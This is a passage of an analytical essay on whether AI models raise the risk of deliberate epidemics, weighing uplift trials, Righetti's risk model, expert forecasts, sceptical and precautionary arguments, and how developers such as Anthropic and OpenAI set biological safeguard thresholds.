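On its own, the elevenfold rise among graduates would roughly triple the total risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from assumptions that the trial would not test. Righetti assumes that the same AI would make biologists with doctorates twice as likely to succeed and less educated people ten times as likely, and that everyone except the biologists would be twice as likely to try.

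The assumption about motive is especially important because the effects of motive and ability multiply. In Righetti's model, if graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead the share of graduates who would try to make a weapon rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A trial with volunteers can measure the change in ability, but not whether more people would try to make weapons if it became easier.

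Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without the AI and 0.6% with it. These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his draft first, which probably drew their answers towards his. They still disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Righetti considers the evidence strongest on the number of people in each group and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on how many people would try and whether the viruses they could make would spread.

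### Novices or experts?

Developers have to choose whom to recruit for uplift studies, and biosecurity researchers disagree about which group matters most. The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Even if each is very unlikely to attempt an attack, a model that made a small share of them capable of one could produce a group of capable novices far larger than the number of expert biologists. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI has more room to increase their abilities.

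A large number of actors may not make up for their lack of skill when a project has many steps. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater threat. According to its abstract, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of necessary steps falls.

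A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor has a 30% chance of completing each step of a project while a strong one has a 90% chance. If the project has ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.06 for all the weak actors together and 0.35 for the strong one. If technology cuts the project to five steps, those numbers rise to 24 and 0.6.

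One argument for studying experts first is that they need the least help. They know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If developers wait for a trial in which novices succeed, the warning may come years after the model became useful to trained people.

History gives this argument some support. The FBI suspected a US government biodefence researcher of the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientifically trained members, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. A sceptic could conclude that training and money are not enough. Someone worried about AI could reply that the cult lacked the kind of specific advice a model might now give.

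Nelson also thinks that AI companies and researchers concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states and terrorist groups. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, shares this view. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes them both.

Righetti's figures suggest that both sides could be right at different times. In his model, biologists with doctorates are fewer than one in a thousand people, but without the AI they account for 74% of the risk. With the AI, graduates account for most of it. But the first result depends on his estimate that these biologists are ten times as likely as graduates to try. If both groups were equally likely to try, the biologists' share would fall to 22%, and no uplift study can settle which figure is right.

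Researchers have tested experts on paper and novices in the laboratory, but there appears to be no published controlled trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work with a model. One reason is that experts differ so much from one another. Researchers could control for these differences by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order. If experts' scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.7, about 20 experts would be enough to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 128 split between two separate groups. The difficulty would be finding tasks that were equally hard but different enough that people couldn't reuse what they had learned from the model.

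Volunteers also differ from determined attackers, whatever their training. Active Site's participants worked alone and for a limited time, whereas an attacker could find partners with other skills, pay for help and continue for a year. Volunteers have little reason to persist after repeated failures. Researchers could test how much this matters by offering some of them a large bonus for success. But an attacker would have to work in secret, without a stocked laboratory or safety staff, and at constant risk of arrest. These differences could make a trial either overstate or understate what attackers would achieve. Their effect on uplift is even harder to predict, because extra time and partners would also help attackers who had no model.

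Trials of experts seem more useful as an early warning, while trials of novices seem more useful for checking whether the number of capable people is about to rise sharply. A developer can't use one kind of trial for both purposes.

### The sceptical case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Studies that compared language models with the internet had not found a statistically significant uplift. They also argued that even if models did improve access to information, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and specialist skills. They found no empirical study that linked better information to success at these later stages, and they called for "whole-chain" analysis that covers all of them.

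The argument that null results show little added risk is weak because it relied mainly on the RAND and OpenAI studies, which were too small to rule out a substantial uplift. Peppin and colleagues noted the small samples but still inferred that current models did not meaningfully increase biological risk.

The argument about the whole chain has held up better. Active Site later found that giving novices access to models that outscored virologists on written tests did not measurably increase the number who completed its core laboratory tasks. Peppin and colleagues also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make such a weapon. Righetti's model gives 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, so the figure is very uncertain.

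Peppin and colleagues recommended that researchers concentrate on models built or trained for biology instead of on all general-purpose ones. That recommendation has held up poorly, because within five months OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, had matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Still, Peppin and colleagues described biological harm from AI as a future risk and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

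Sceptics can also point to similar warnings in the past. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, treated the fear that amateur biology would equip terrorists as one of several "myths". They traced it to a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off", and nobody is known to have started an epidemic from such a laboratory in the more than twenty years since.

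Biological terrorism has been very rare. A review cited by Righetti found that it killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. But the absence of a deliberate epidemic is weak evidence about small annual risks. If the risk had been 0.15% a year, there would have been a 93% chance of seeing none in 50 years. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would still have been 61%. Fifty years without one are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 6%, so we can't use history to distinguish between Righetti's estimates with and without AI.

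### The precautionary case

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of biological attacks mostly to technical difficulty and argues that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, the historical record gives no reason to expect attacks to stay rare if a technology removes that difficulty.

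Sceptics reply that biological attacks might instead be rare because few people have a motive to carry them out. Few terrorists may want a weapon that could kill their own supporters, and those who want to kill can use simpler methods. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people rarely attempt what they expect to fail at. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly argues that the obstacles to an attack are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is reducing them.

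The other precautionary argument is that a small probability of an enormous harm can justify considerable expense. Righetti's scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion using a standard American figure for preventing a death. Harm on that scale would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

Estimates of the average death toll per epidemic depend heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range drops to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. An analyst who doubts that a lone attacker could cause the largest epidemics would therefore estimate much less expected harm from the same uplift. Righetti argues for targeted safeguards and warns against overreaction, because natural pandemics and other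 health problems also need money and attention.

This reply weakens the case for drastic measures more than the case for cheap ones. Even a quarter of Righetti's estimate would be about 3,000 expected deaths a year. The sceptical case is strongest against anyone who treats a high test score as proof of danger, but it does not show that the risk is too small to guard against.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

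The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

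The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test. If AI allowed half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

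Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also achieved another capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts were wrong about timing, but this doesn't mean that the risk had risen to 1.5%. An expert who expected the capability in the 2030s might have imagined that an AI that reached it by 2026 would also be far more advanced in other ways. The forecast would then partly reflect those other advances, not just the test score. The experts also, oddly, gave a slightly higher estimate for AI matching virologists on a written test than for AI enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, which is much closer to the harm itself.

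A later survey gives another reason for caution. Parry and colleagues, also at the institute, questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists. The forecasters' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even with a slightly broader definition that included outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but o3's result does not seem to have increased the estimated risk fivefold.

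In the same survey, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk after learning that Active Site's trial had found no significant uplift, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without one. Their median estimate for this fivefold uplift was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

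Both surveys counted accidental releases as well as attacks. If half of the 0.3% came from accidents that the model did not affect, the risk from attacks would have to rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, almost fourfold, for the total to reach 0.7%. The forecasters may therefore have expected uplift to increase the risk from attacks by a larger factor than the total risk.

The estimates behind these medians also varied widely. In the initial survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed after participants saw the trial's result and one another's answers.

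### How developers have decided

Developers had to judge the risk of their models while this disagreement was unresolved. In 2024, OpenAI found that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Peppin and colleagues report that OpenAI still rated the risk as limited, because non-experts would need hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

By 2025, developers had begun to add safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters for dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold that required these safeguards, but it could not rule this out the way it had for earlier models.

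Anthropic considered its small planning trial, which had found uplift, alongside written tests and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The trial could add to the case for safeguards, but with so few participants, a null result would have been too imprecise to show that safeguards were unnecessary.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks online, as having "High" biological capability and added safeguards. Shortly before, it had warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats (quoted by Righetti). OpenAI called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Human uplift trials seem to have played little part, since the Future of Life Institute's comparison that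 month listed none for OpenAI's current models.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic treats its threshold for help with known weapons as reached, but not its higher threshold for help with novel weapons. For the higher threshold, it relied largely on automated tests and small expert panels, and gave weight to critical gaps in the experts' plans. Those gaps are relevant evidence, but results from a handful of experts can't rule out that another team would have closed them. If Anthropic had applied its Opus 4 reasoning just as strictly here, it might have had to treat the higher threshold as reached too.

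The difference has a practical reason. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it already had safeguards to add, and most users could continue as before. Safeguards against well-resourced teams working on new weapons would probably cost more and restrict more legitimate research, so a developer has more reason to ask for positive evidence before adding them. Anthropic would be easier to hold to account if it stated how much evidence each threshold requires.

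No newer decision seems to have changed this position. Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold in September 2026. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) announced no new threshold decision, but reported that the company's own evaluations show that advanced models can meaningfully assist biological work. OpenAI plans to give trusted institutions access to stronger capabilities for defence, and wants evaluations to measure the defensive benefits as well as the risk of misuse.

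### Is "cannot rule out" a sound rule?

A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger avoids treating a null result as proof of safety. This rule also gives developers a reason to run better studies, because only a precise study could justify weaker safeguards. Whether the rule is worth following depends on the safeguards' drawbacks and how much harm they would prevent.

Suppose a developer's safeguards would prevent only a tenth of the added harm in Righetti's scenario, because some attackers would get past them or use another model. If the added harm is $100 billion a year, the safeguards would prevent $10 billion of it. If they cost $500 million a year, they are worthwhile as long as the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 5%. A null result from a small study would rarely lower the chance below 5%. But if the developer instead delayed the model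 at a cost of $20 billion, the delay would cost more than it saved even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold.

These figures are only as reliable as the estimate of harm, which Righetti puts between about $10 billion and $1 trillion a year. Across that range, the break-even probability for the cheaper safeguards would fall from 50% to 0.5%. The calculation supports inexpensive, reversible safeguards better than it supports long delays.

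The rule also needs a stated effect size, because no study can rule out every possible uplift. Righetti's threshold of 10 percentage points is one candidate. With 25 people per group, a study would detect a rise from 1% to 11% only about one time in nine, so a null result from a study that small would be almost useless for applying the rule. Researchers would need roughly 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

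Active Site's trial was nearly that large, and its results ruled out a 10-point gain on its core tasks but not a doubling of the success rate. A developer using Righetti's 10-point threshold still couldn't have relied on that result alone, because the threshold is meant for a longer trial with a more complete task.
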